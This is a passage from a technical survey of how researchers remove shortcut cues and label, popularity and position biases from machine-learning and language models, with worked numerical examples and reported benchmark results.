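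The last column of the table shows their remedy, robust self-training. The full model first labels a large set of unlabelled examples, and a new model without the cue then trains on these and the original labelled data. In the linear setting, given enough unlabelled examples, the new model learns to reconstruct the cue's contribution from the core features and makes the same predictions as the full model. In the two-feature example it learns [2, α]. It therefore copies the full model's bad guesses as well as its good ones, and at α = −2 plain deletion would be better.

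In practice, self-training recovered all of the lost accuracy on Double-MNIST, most of it on CelebA and about half on toxic comments. It also did better than the theory predicts for people wearing only earrings, reaching 58.7% accuracy compared with the full model's 33.3%. The method needs unlabelled examples for which the cue is known, and the two image tasks used 50,000 of them.

### When one shortcut replaces another

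Deleting a cue can also increase a model's reliance on the cues that remain. Suppose the true weights are θ* = [2, 2, 2] and two cues have weights [1, −3, 0] and [1, 0, −3]. The single training example [1, 0, 0] sets both cues to 1 and the target to 2. A model with both cues splits the weight evenly among the first feature and the two cues, with 2/3 on each. Without the second cue, the weight on the first cue rises to 1. The model's combined weights on the core features then change from [2, −2, −2] to [2, −3, 0]. The weight on the third feature gets closer to the true value of 2, but the weight on the second gets further away.

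Khani and Liang saw the same effect on CelebA when they started with hair colour and earrings as cues, then removed hair colour. Overall accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 83.5%, but robust accuracy against changes to earrings fell from 68.5% to 66.7%, and accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Conversely, *MiMu* (2025) found that transformers relied less on image backgrounds when the training images also contained a watermark cue.

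The effect can be much larger in deeper networks. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) names it after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. The paper introduces UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In the training images, the background matches the vehicle type 95% of the time, and so does a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table shows accuracy on data like the training data, and how many points it drops when one or both cues match the wrong vehicle type.

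| UrbanCars | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Drop: background misleads | Drop: object misleads | Drop: both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

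Group DRO, the worst-group training method described earlier, reduced the effect of whichever cue the developers had labelled and at least doubled the effect of the other. When the developers labelled both cues, it reduced both effects, but in-distribution accuracy fell by 6 points.

Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on top of one shared network. Each final layer learns from images with one kind of edit, such as swapped backgrounds, so the developer has to know in advance which cues to edit. Another classifier estimates which kind of edit a new image most resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method reduced the accuracy lost to an added watermark from 25.4 to 6.2 percentage points, while ordinary accuracy fell from 76.39% to 76.25%.

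Accuracy on one group can fall without the model relying more on another cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear classifier trained on data in which some cues have been replaced by random values. In one version of the theory, the core and each cue have a strength equal to the log-odds that they are right, as in the previous section's decomposition. The classifier is right about a group if the strength of the core, plus the strengths of the cues that agree with the label, minus the strengths of the cues that disagree, is above zero. Cues with random values drop out of the sum, and the weights on the others stay the same.

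Suppose the core has strength 1.5, cue A has 2 and cue B has 1. Where A misleads and B agrees, the sum is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so the classifier is right. Randomising B lowers the sum to −0.5 and makes the classifier wrong, because B had been offsetting the error from A. Where both cues mislead, randomising B raises the sum from −1.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that the worst group's accuracy never falls as developers randomise more cues, although other groups' accuracy can. Developers don't always need to remove every cue, because randomising A alone leaves a sum of at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for every group in this example.

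Alavi tested this on photographs of birds with two cues, the background and a watermark, using a network pretrained on ImageNet. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Careless removal can also do damage. When 5% of the background edits also swapped the bird for one of the other class, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

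### Penalties that shrink the core features too

Developers who don't know which features are shortcuts sometimes penalise all large weights and hope that the weights on shortcuts shrink most. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows how this can also suppress core features. The paper's model predicts an outcome from causes the developer knows, causes the developer has not identified, and shortcuts. The developer cannot tell the last two apart, so the penalty applies to both.

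A penalty on squared weights (L2) shrinks the unidentified causes along with the shortcuts. A penalty on absolute weights (L1) favours using few features, so in a synthetic test where one shortcut summarised two unidentified causes, it moved all the weight onto the shortcut. Only one method succeeded in all three synthetic tests. It penalised each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated causal effect, and the experimenters had set the shortcut's effect close to zero in advance.

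On real data, the results depended on how the shortcut was related to the other features. For handwritten digits with colour as the shortcut, a suitable penalty greatly improved the ranking of test examples. In MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the shortcut was the presence of negation words. Penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on it also made predictions worse. Negation was no longer linked to contradiction in the test data, so the loss of a helpful cue cannot fully explain the harm.

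Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, calculate when a penalty can remove a shortcut and keep a core feature. Their penalty targets features whose link to the label varies between environments, meaning training sets from different sources. In their simplest model, a feature has predictive signal a and sensitivity γ to the environment, and μ is the strength of the ordinary penalty on large weights. The feature disappears once the strength of the environment penalty exceeds

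(a²/μ − μ) / γ

With a = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, an environment penalty of strength 2.4 removes a shortcut with γ = 1, while removing a core feature with γ = 0.1 takes a strength of 24. Any strength between these values removes the shortcut and keeps the core feature but shrinks it. At 2.4, the core feature's effective weight is already about a fifth lower than it would be without the environment penalty. Small samples make it harder to remove the shortcut without damaging the core feature, because chance differences between environments make stable features look unstable. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, damage to the stable features began at weaker penalties with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. Small neural networks showed qualitatively similar patterns, though at different penalty strengths.

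Choosing the strength of an L2 penalty by ordinary validation can leave a model relying on a redundant cue. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove that linear regression with more examples than features and no penalty has zero reliance on such a cue on average. An L2 penalty often improves in-distribution performance, but it spreads some weight onto the cue. With enough data, and under some conditions on the features, reliance is positive and still rising with the penalty at the strength that gives the best in-distribution performance. This probably explains why an L2 penalty sometimes increased the model's dependence on a shortcut in Hong and colleagues' synthetic tests, even though they argue that it can only reduce the shortcut's weight.

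### How far the linear results carry over

Nobody can check Khani and Liang's condition directly for a large network, because it requires the true weights and a fixed list of features, and a network learns its own features. Some of the theory extends to nonlinear models. Bombari and Mondelli show that a very wide network with a random, fixed first layer behaves like linear regression with an L2 penalty, even without an explicit penalty, and so keeps some reliance on the cue. Ordinary two-layer networks also kept some reliance on the cue in Bombari and Mondelli's experiments on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks.

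An easy cue can also slow the learning of the core feature in networks that learn their features, an effect that the linear theory leaves out. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found this in small networks trained on artificial tasks with unlimited data. Breaking the link between cue and label before training can therefore improve what the network learns about the core feature. They also found that largely separate groups of units learned the cue and the core feature, and that the cue units persisted after the network had mastered the core feature. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data improved robustness mainly by reducing the weight on the cue units. This correction leaves the core features intact, so it avoids the damage that cruder removal can cause.

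Retraining only the last layer works only if the network has already learned the core features, which depends heavily on pretraining. In Alavi's bird experiment, retraining the last layer of the pretrained network gave 95.7% worst-group accuracy, close to the 98.2% from retraining all of it. Alavi also trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four added cues, each right 95% of the time. Retraining its last layer gave only 19.0%, against 71.3% for retraining the whole network. The uncorrected network had scored 99.2% in-distribution, but using the animals alone, a network could reach only about 73%, so full correction was bound to lower accuracy substantially on data like the training data.

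A model pretrained on broad data has probably seen variation in many features that a small fine-tuning set leaves out. This should make the loss that Khani and Liang describe less common, although none of these experiments measured it in a large language model. But broad pretraining does not remove the shortcuts themselves. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and that adding a similar watermark to any picture made models more likely to answer "carton". CLIP, which was trained on at least hundreds of millions of captioned images, showed the same tendency without any training on ImageNet, and its training data also contains watermarked cartons. Some large pretrained models relied less on one shortcut but more on another. One version of SWAG, pretrained on 3.6 billion images, lost 20 points of accuracy on artistic renditions of objects,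 compared with 50 for a standard model, but it lost 10.4 points when the background no longer matched the object, compared with 5.4 for the standard model.

In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), reinforcement learning taught language-model agents to run unnecessary searches on maths problems whenever the prompt contained a superficial cue. The habit appeared when the cue matched the task in at least 80% of the training examples and largely vanished at 70% or below. An added reward for using tools only when the problem required them nearly eliminated the habit, and accuracy stayed the same or improved relative to a baseline without the cue. Unlike deleting a cue, which only removes information, the reward gave the agents new information about when a search was needed.

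## Correcting preferences for frequent labels and popular answers

A model can favour one answer regardless of the input. A language model that sorts reviews by sentiment may favour "positive" for all of them, because the word is common in its training text or because the last example in the prompt was positive. In the log-odds formula given earlier, such a preference is a constant added to the evidence from every input. *Prior correction* estimates this constant and subtracts it. Researchers usually call this "calibration", though the word more often means matching a model's confidence to its accuracy.

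### Dividing out a preference

To estimate the preference, a developer gives the model an input without content, such as "N/A" in place of a review, and records the probability of each label. For each real review, the developer then divides each label's probability by the one recorded for that label and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the model gives a review a 0.6 probability of being positive and gives "N/A" 0.7. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857 for positive and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333 for negative, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61, so the prediction flips to negative. The same happens to every review the model had placed between 0.5 and 0.7. With two labels, the correction only moves the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves the ranking of the reviews unchanged.

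If half of all real reviews are positive and the 0.7 is an artefact of the prompt, then 0.39 is the right probability, provided the rest of the model's evidence is sound. Changing the prediction from positive to negative then raises accuracy on such reviews from 39% to 61%. But if 70% of real reviews are positive and the model had used that fact correctly, 0.6 was already right, and the change lowers accuracy on them from 60% to 40%. The test with "N/A" gives 0.7 in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to tell which case applies.

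A developer who knows the true label frequencies can put them back in:

corrected probability of a label ∝ model's probability × true frequency / estimated preference

With 70% positive reviews, this turns 0.39 back into 0.6. Many methods leave out the true frequency, which amounts to assuming that all labels are equally common. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) lists this assumption as its main limitation. It reports testing two existing techniques for estimating the frequencies from unlabelled test data, but they gave plausible estimates in only a few runs.

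### Inputs that only look neutral

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced the version with an empty input in *Calibrate Before Use* and named it contextual calibration. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on prompts with up to eight solved examples and found that the models favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, as well as words common in the training text. When a prompt had three positive reviews followed by a negative one, a small GPT-3 model labelled nearly 90% of a balanced test set negative. On a balanced set of encyclopaedia topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

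Correction often helped a great deal. With four examples in the prompt, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. On the encyclopaedia topics, with no examples, accuracy rose from 22.0% to 59.7%. Correction lowered average accuracy in nine of the 88 comparisons in the main results. Eight of those drops were smaller than one percentage point. The ninth was from 97.9% to 95.5%, for a model extracting departure dates from flight queries. A model that is nearly always right has little preference left to correct, so errors in estimating that preference are more likely to do harm.

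These gains also depend on short prompts. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) applied the same correction to models such as LLaMA-65B with many more examples in the prompt, and found that it generally made little difference.

An input without content can still favour a label. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that correcting the open model GPT-J with "N/A" as the contentless input made it slightly too inclined to call reviews positive. Using "N/A" also completely misses a preference that the subject's vocabulary alone can trigger. On a set of tweets that were hateful about half the time, GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets.

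Their method therefore estimates the preference by averaging the model's label probabilities over 20 strings of random words, each as long as a typical text and drawn from the unlabelled test texts. It then divides the model's probabilities for each actual text by these averages. The table gives macro-F1 scores with eight examples in the prompt. Macro-F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, which combine the share of a label's predictions that are right with the share of its cases that the model finds.

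| Model and task | Uncorrected | Empty-input correction | Correction with words from the test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, hateful tweets | 32.8 | 36.4 | 61.2 |
| GPT-J, ironic tweets | 60.0 | 50.3 | 62.4 |
| GPT-J, offensive tweets | 59.4 | 51.0 | 68.3 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | 91.0 | 90.8 | 94.0 |
| GPT-3, ironic tweets | 42.7 | 37.5 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3, news topics | 79.9 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| GPT-3, inference between sentences (CB) | 53.7 | 49.0 | 51.1 |

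The empty-input correction lowered GPT-J's score on 12 of the 24 datasets, a much worse result than in Zhao and colleagues' tests. On average across the 24, it raised the score only from about 49 to 50, while the correction that used words from the test texts raised it to 59. This second correction lowered the score only for GPT-3 on CB, where results varied by almost 9 points with the choice of examples. Correction can therefore do harm even when the labels are balanced, if the preference is poorly estimated.

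### Uneven labels

Macro-F1 gives rare and common labels equal weight, which favours correction. Results on those 24 datasets are therefore not a good test of what happens when a preference for the common label is justified, even though 19 of them have imbalanced labels.

Suppose that 90% of texts are neutral and 10% hateful, and that the content alone gives the right label 80% of the time for both kinds. As in the earlier break-even example, a model that correctly weighs content and label frequency always answers "neutral". Its accuracy is 90%, but its macro-F1 is 47 because it never finds a hateful text. Removing its preference for the frequent label lowers accuracy to 80% and raises macro-F1 to 66. A moderator who wants to find hateful posts would probably prefer the corrected model, while someone who wants the fewest errors would not. Fei and colleagues' gains in macro-F1 therefore don't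 show that accuracy rose on the uneven datasets.

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) estimates the preference by averaging the model's predictions over a batch of real inputs. This avoids the need to find a neutral input, but it cannot distinguish an unjustified preference from a real difference in label frequency. If 70% of the inputs are positive and the model's probabilities are perfect, its probability for the positive label averages 0.7, and the method divides out a correct preference.

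*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this. It compares the accuracy of several correction methods on eight datasets, using two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Batch calibration raised average accuracy by 2.4 and 1.4 points. It lowered accuracy only on MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing and about two thirds of the pairs do. These losses were only 0.6 and 0.4 points, and some other corrections raised accuracy on MRPC by several points, so the uneven labels explain at most part of the losses.

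Accuracy fell more when Tan and colleagues estimated the preference separately for each question. Each prompt contained three solved examples, chosen because they shared many words with the question. Contextual calibration then lowered accuracy in 10 of 16 comparisons. When the models classified YouTube comments as spam or genuine, it lowered accuracy by 7.7 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger. Batch calibration for each question reduced it by 9.4 and 6.6 points on the same comments.

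A likely reason is that the examples' labels were useful evidence. If the three comments most similar to a new one are all spam, the new one is probably spam too. But the model still prefers "spam" after reading them when the new comment is replaced with "N/A", so the correction treats that preference as bias and removes it. With randomly chosen examples, the same preference would be almost no evidence about the new comment.

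Tan and colleagues' own method learns from labelled data how much of the preference to remove. It measures the "surprise" of each example's label, which is higher when the model gave that label a lower probability before reading it. A label with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, while one with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1. A small neural network uses the sequence of surprise values to calculate an adjustment for each label. Average accuracy rose from 74.1% to 78.7% for the smaller model and from 77.4% to 81.0% for the larger, and it did not fall on any dataset. However, the method needs labels from the task, which also carry information about how common each answer is.

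### Popular options in multiple-choice questions

A model may also favour an answer because it is famous. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) measures an option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views between 2015 and 2024, scaled so that the most popular option in each question scores 1. This is a reasonable proxy for how familiar a name is to a model, since page views had an average rank correlation of 0.70, across 22 open models, with the probability the model gave to the name on its own.

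GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each of 12,210 questions from four datasets. Each question has several variants, which use three of these wrong answers chosen by fixed rules. Most variants differ only in their wrong options. The table gives average accuracy over the 22 models and four datasets, before and after a correction for popularity.

| Variant | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
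| Random wrong options | 42.5 | 49.6 |
| Popular trap: the three most popular wrong options, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8 | 75.8 |
| One very popular wrong option and two of medium popularity | 40.1 | 55.9 |
| Reverse control: all wrong options less popular than the right answer | 43.3 | 45.8 |
| "None of the above" is right | 14.5 | 25.9 |

The correction multiplies each option's probability by a weight that falls as popularity rises, then rescales the results. In one of Abdallah and colleagues' worked examples, the model gives a famous wrong option 0.40 and the less famous right answer 0.20. The weights for these options are 0.27 and 0.72, so the products are 0.107 and 0.144, and the right answer now ranks higher. The strength of the correction depends on features such as the model's confidence and the popularity of its first choice. A small regression model, fitted to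 a labelled tenth of the data, estimates this strength.

The 32-point gain in the popular trap is weak evidence of improvement on ordinary questions. The right answer in the trap is always the least popular option, so a rule that ignored the question and picked the most obscure name would score 100%, and any correction that favours obscure names benefits. On one of the datasets, Falcon-7B did little better than chance, with 26.7% accuracy on random wrong options and 27.4% in the trap. The correction raised accuracy to 39.2% on random wrong options and 81.4% in the trap. Only the wrong options differed between the two tests, and the model can hardly have had enough hidden knowledge of the answers to explain the score in the trap.

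The gain of about 7 points with random wrong options is a better guide, but is probably also too high. The researchers kept only questions with at least three wrong candidates more popular than the right answer, which excludes many questions with famous answers. In the reverse control, accuracy rose slightly, although a correction that always penalised fame would have lowered it substantially. The estimated strength of the correction was probably low there, since the labelled questions can show whether popular answers tend to be right or wrong. Some questions also lacked three less popular wrong candidates, and for these the researchers reused the random wrong options. Accuracy could therefore have fallen on questions where the right answer really was the most famous, even though the average rose.

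The underlying preference seems real but smaller than the trap suggests. Replacing random wrong options with famous ones did not lower the open models' average accuracy, and Abdallah and colleagues note that a famous but irrelevant name can be easier to rule out. Every wrong option in the trap was meant to be more popular than the right answer, which explains their finding that 99.8% of errors in the trap, on questions that models had answered correctly without options, went to a more popular name. The "none of the above" variant is more informative because it offers one very famous name and two obscure ones, all wrong. Models chose the famous name 34% of the time and the right answer 11%, which leaves an average of about 27% for each obscure name.

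Commercial models lost accuracy in the trap. On questions that require combining several facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% with random wrong options to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 62.8% to 55.4%. Both models are about a year old or more. Outside developers could not easily apply this correction to them, because it requires the probability of each option, which most commercial interfaces do not provide.

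### Tests that reverse the answer frequencies

The popular trap resembles an older problem in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. The model can often answer correctly without using the image. For example, it can answer "yellow" when asked what color a banana is, because most bananas are yellow. Researchers call this reliance on the question alone a language prior. The VQA-CP benchmark was meant to expose it by making the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data.

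A method can score well on such a benchmark by reversing the prior instead of removing it. Suppose 80% of the answers to one type of yes-or-no question are "yes" in training, but only 20% are in the test. A model that ignores the image and always gives the rarer training answer, "no", scores 80% on the test but would score 20% on data like the training data.

Damien Teney and colleagues argued in 2020 that most published methods for VQA-CP relied on knowing how its designers had split the data, often by inverting the training frequencies in this way. Random answers beat the best published results on some types of question. Teney and colleagues also criticised the usual practice of retraining a model on a more balanced dataset before testing its ordinary accuracy, because the result did not show how much accuracy the model trained for VQA-CP would have lost on data like its own training data.

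In the same year, Robik Shrestha and colleagues examined methods that train a model to rely on the parts of an image that people consider relevant to the question. Training with random or irrelevant parts improved VQA-CP scores about as much. They concluded that the methods worked by keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely (regularisation), not by improving its use of the image. The higher scores were still useful to anyone facing the same shift in answers, but they were not evidence that the model had learned to rely on the relevant parts.

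### Contrastive decoding and the share of "yes" answers

Contrastive decoding applies a similar idea to each image separately. Its purpose is to stop models from describing objects that are not there, known as object hallucination. In one version, the model processes the question once with the original image and once with a noisy copy. For each possible next word, the method computes

corrected score = original score + α × (original score − score with the noisy image)

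where the scores are log-probabilities up to a constant and α is usually 1. The noisy image plays the part of "N/A" in contextual calibration. With little to see, the model should fall back on its language prior, and subtracting that score should leave what the image contributes.

Yin, Si and Wang tested this in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for half of them. The table gives results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model, on two of the benchmark's subsets. The adversarial subset asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

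| | COCO random: accuracy (%) | COCO random: "yes" answers (%) | GQA adversarial: accuracy (%) | GQA adversarial: "yes" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| Noisy image only | 76.7 | 28.2 | 71.5 | 41.3 |
| Contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

The noisy image made the model answer "no" more often, so subtracting its scores pushed answers towards "yes". This helped on the first subset, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, and hurt on the second, where it already said "yes" too often. Two sham methods had much the same effect. Yin and colleagues raised accuracy on the first subset to 87.6% by asking the model to answer "yes" if possible, and to 89.6% by changing "no" to "yes" in close cases. The second figure was higher than the result for contrastive decoding.

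A second part of the apparent gain comes from the way models choose words. Many evaluations sample answers according to their probability, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Contrastive decoding includes a filter that discards any word with less than a set fraction of the top word's probability, commonly a tenth. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the model assigns 91.2% to "no" and 8.8% to "yes", which is wrong. Sampling would sometimes choose "yes", but the filter removes it because 8.8% is just below the 9.12% threshold. On the adversarial GQA subset, the filter alone raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, and the full method reached 76.4%.

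If contrastive decoding pushed false "yes" answers down more than true ones, that would refute the charge that its gains have nothing to do with hallucination. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, looked for this difference in the same model and found almost none for the version with noisy images. Ranking answers by the size of the push placed a false "yes" above a true one 52% of the time, where chance is 50%, and 96.5% of the false answers moved further towards "yes". Two other versions did better, at 64% and 69%, but one still pushed most false answers towards "yes", and the other shifted scores too little to change many decisions.

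Bendre and colleagues also replaced the whole contrastive term with a single number added to the "yes" score on all 9,000 questions. The best number gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods. They chose it by its accuracy on the benchmark itself, so the 86.9% is slightly inflated. But a constant contains no information about any particular image, which suggests that contrastive decoding on this benchmark is at best an indirect way to correct the model's prior. The version with noisy images pushes answers towards "yes" whichever answer the model already favours, so it can raise accuracy only where the model says "yes" too rarely.

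The contrastive term also did not help with free-form captions, which have no "yes" threshold to move. With random sampling, 57.4% of LLaVA's captions mentioned at least one object that was not in the image, compared with 57.2% for contrastive decoding, 53.4% for the filter alone and 50.0% for greedy decoding. When Bendre and colleagues kept the filter but replaced the contrastive term with random noise of similar size, the figure was 51.4%. Greedy decoding also did best on the two newer open models they tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

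## Correcting preferences for position

The order of the options in an exam question usually has nothing to do with which one is right, and an examiner can make sure of this by shuffling them. A preference for one position then produces some correct answers by luck, but it should produce more wrong ones. Removing it should raise accuracy, whereas removing a preference for the most common label can discard useful information. Some corrections for position have raised accuracy by several points, but others have lowered it, mostly because they also gave the model an unfamiliar input or disabled something it needed.

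Researchers use "position bias" to describe three problems. A model may prefer the letter A, wherever the option marked A appears in the list. It may prefer the first option, whatever its letter. With a long prompt, it may make better use of information at the beginning and end than in the middle (an effect called "lost in the middle"). Unlike the preference for popular answers, none of these depends on the content of the options.

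### Letter and place

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, an option's letter matches its position, because A always comes first. Zheng and colleagues separated the effects of letter and position in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In one test they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. In another they removed the letters and had the model write out the option it chose, which leaves only a preference for position. For each letter, they took the questions where it was the correct answer and calculated the share the model got right. Their measure of bias is the standard deviation of these shares, which is zero if the model does equally well on all letters.

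| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MMLU: bias | MMLU: accuracy (%) | ARC (school science): bias | ARC: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Instruction to consider the options without bias | 6.1 | 66.3 | 3.9 | 84.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.5 | 66.8 | 3.4 | 84.5 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

Removing the letters eliminated most of the bias and shuffling them hardly changed it, so this model's preference was mainly for letters. Llama-30B, by contrast, still strongly preferred certain positions without the letters. In Llama-2-70B, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on both benchmarks, which suggests that its letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out, as the two cues did in Alavi's example.

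Shuffling the letters lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, although their order has no bearing on the answer. Zheng and colleagues had expected some loss because an order such as B, D, A, C is unusual. Removing the letters made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered accuracy for most of the 20 models they tested. The open models had no letter to choose in that test, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the options' full texts, adjusted for length. Earlier research had found that this method works less well than asking for a letter. The loss from removing the letters therefore comes from the evaluation method and doesn't show that the letter preference was useful.

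### Dividing out the letter

Zheng and colleagues' own correction, PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation"), leaves the prompt alone and adjusts the output probabilities. It assumes that

probability of a letter ∝ preference for the letter × support for the option next to it

PriDe estimates the preference by rotating the options so that each appears once beside each letter, then averaging each letter's log probability over the rotations. Each letter's average includes the support for every option exactly once, so any difference between the averages must come from the preference.

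Suppose a model favours position A over position B by 2 to 1, and the content supports the right option over the wrong one by 3 to 2. When the right option is at B, the odds of the model choosing A are 2 × 2/3, or 4 to 3, so it wrongly chooses A with a probability of 57%. When the right option is at A, the odds of A are 2 × 3/2, or 3 to 1. The geometric mean of 4/3 and 3 is 2, which recovers the preference for position A. When the right option is at B, dividing 4/3 by 2 gives corrected odds of 2 to 3 for A, so the right option has a probability of 60%.

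Rotation takes one run per option. PriDe saves time by rotating only a small sample, such as 5% of the test questions, and using the average preference measured on that sample to correct the rest. It needs no labels, and because it uses real questions, it needs no neutral input such as "N/A".

PriDe usually raised accuracy on the three benchmarks the researchers used. Most of the answers it changed were ones the model had little confidence in, as the log-odds formula predicts, because a constant shift can reverse only close decisions. Accuracy fell slightly in some cases where the researchers estimated the preference on one kind of question, such as humanities, and applied it to a very different kind, such as school science. Like most such corrections, PriDe also assumes that right answers are spread evenly across the letters, so it could lower the score on the invented exam, where 75% of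 the answers are at A.

### A fall to chance that is probably an artefact

*SCOPE*, by Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), reports a much larger loss. It tested Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, on MMLU questions with or without letters labelling the options, and with the options in their original order or shuffled.

| Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy (%) | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
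| With letters | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Without letters | 67.1 | 23.8 |

Either change alone lowered the model's score by 3 points or less, but both together lowered it to slightly below 25%, the score expected from random guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B fell to 23.2%, 25.5% and 26.4%. Jeong and colleagues conclude that letters and order had inflated the scores with answers that were correct by luck, and that the remaining scores reflect the models' "pure skill".

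Position preferences that happened to match the right answers cannot explain a fall this large. With the ordinary prompt, Claude spread its choices almost evenly over the four positions. The reported deviation from an even spread implies that no position received more than about 34% of the choices. A model that chose positions at these rates without reading the options would score at most 34%, even if every right answer were in the position it chose most often, and Claude scored 67.6%. Shuffling also breaks any link between position and answer whether or not the options have letters, and with letters it lowered the score by only 3 points.

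A loss of ability is hardly more plausible. Claude scored 67.1% when the options had no letters but kept their original order, and a reader who doesn't know that order can't tell when a list without letters has been shuffled. If the model had memorised the original order from its training data, shuffling should have lowered its score with letters too. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, also presented MMLU options without letters, in several orders, and found only slightly lower accuracy than with letters or numbers. Even with the full SCOPE method, which moves the options and removes their letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 417 of 500 commonsense questions correctly in at least three of five attempts, compared with 419 without it.

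The most likely explanation is a scoring error. If a scorer checks answers to the shuffled questions against the answer key for the original order, about one in four will match, however much the model knows. Strong and weak models would all score about 25%, as these four did, although their ordinary scores ranged from about 63% to 85%. Jeong and colleagues report no such error, so this is an inference from their numbers. Still, the 23.8% is not good evidence that removing both cues makes a model worse, or that the model knew so little to begin with.

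In another experiment, they moved every right answer to the position each model chose least often, which gives a more believable measure of lucky hits. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.3 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 6.1 for Llama 3 8B and 13.7 for Claude 3 Haiku. This is the worst placement for each model, so spreading the answers evenly would lower accuracy less.

The full SCOPE method also goes beyond an even spread. It measures how often a model picks each position when the question has no content, then places right answers more often in the positions the model rarely picks. If a model picks the first of two options 80% of the time, SCOPE puts the right answer second 80% of the time. A model guessing by position alone then scores 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the method penalises the preference instead of cancelling it.

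### How the architecture favours some places

Preferences for position and the uneven use of long prompts come partly from the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token (a word or part of a word) gather information from other tokens, with weights that sum to 1. Under causal attention, a token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. Position encoding gives the model information about each token's position. With rotary encoding, the most common form, attention tends to weaken as the distance between tokens grows.

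Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, calculate how such effects add up over many layers. For example, if each of three tokens attends equally to itself and to every token before it, the third token holds one third of each after one layer. After two layers, 61% of it comes from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from the third, because the second and third tokens already contained some of the first. Causal attention thus favours early tokens, and this bias grows as layers are added.

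Residual connections work in the opposite direction. Each layer adds its output to its input, so a token keeps much of its own content. If that retained content makes up half of the mixture in every layer, the shares after two layers become 32%, 24% and 44%, and the middle token now has the least influence. A position encoding that favours nearby tokens further increases the influence of those at the end of the list. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, predictions of each token's influence were about 85% closer to the measured values when they included an estimate of the strength of each layer's residual connections than when they were based on attention alone.

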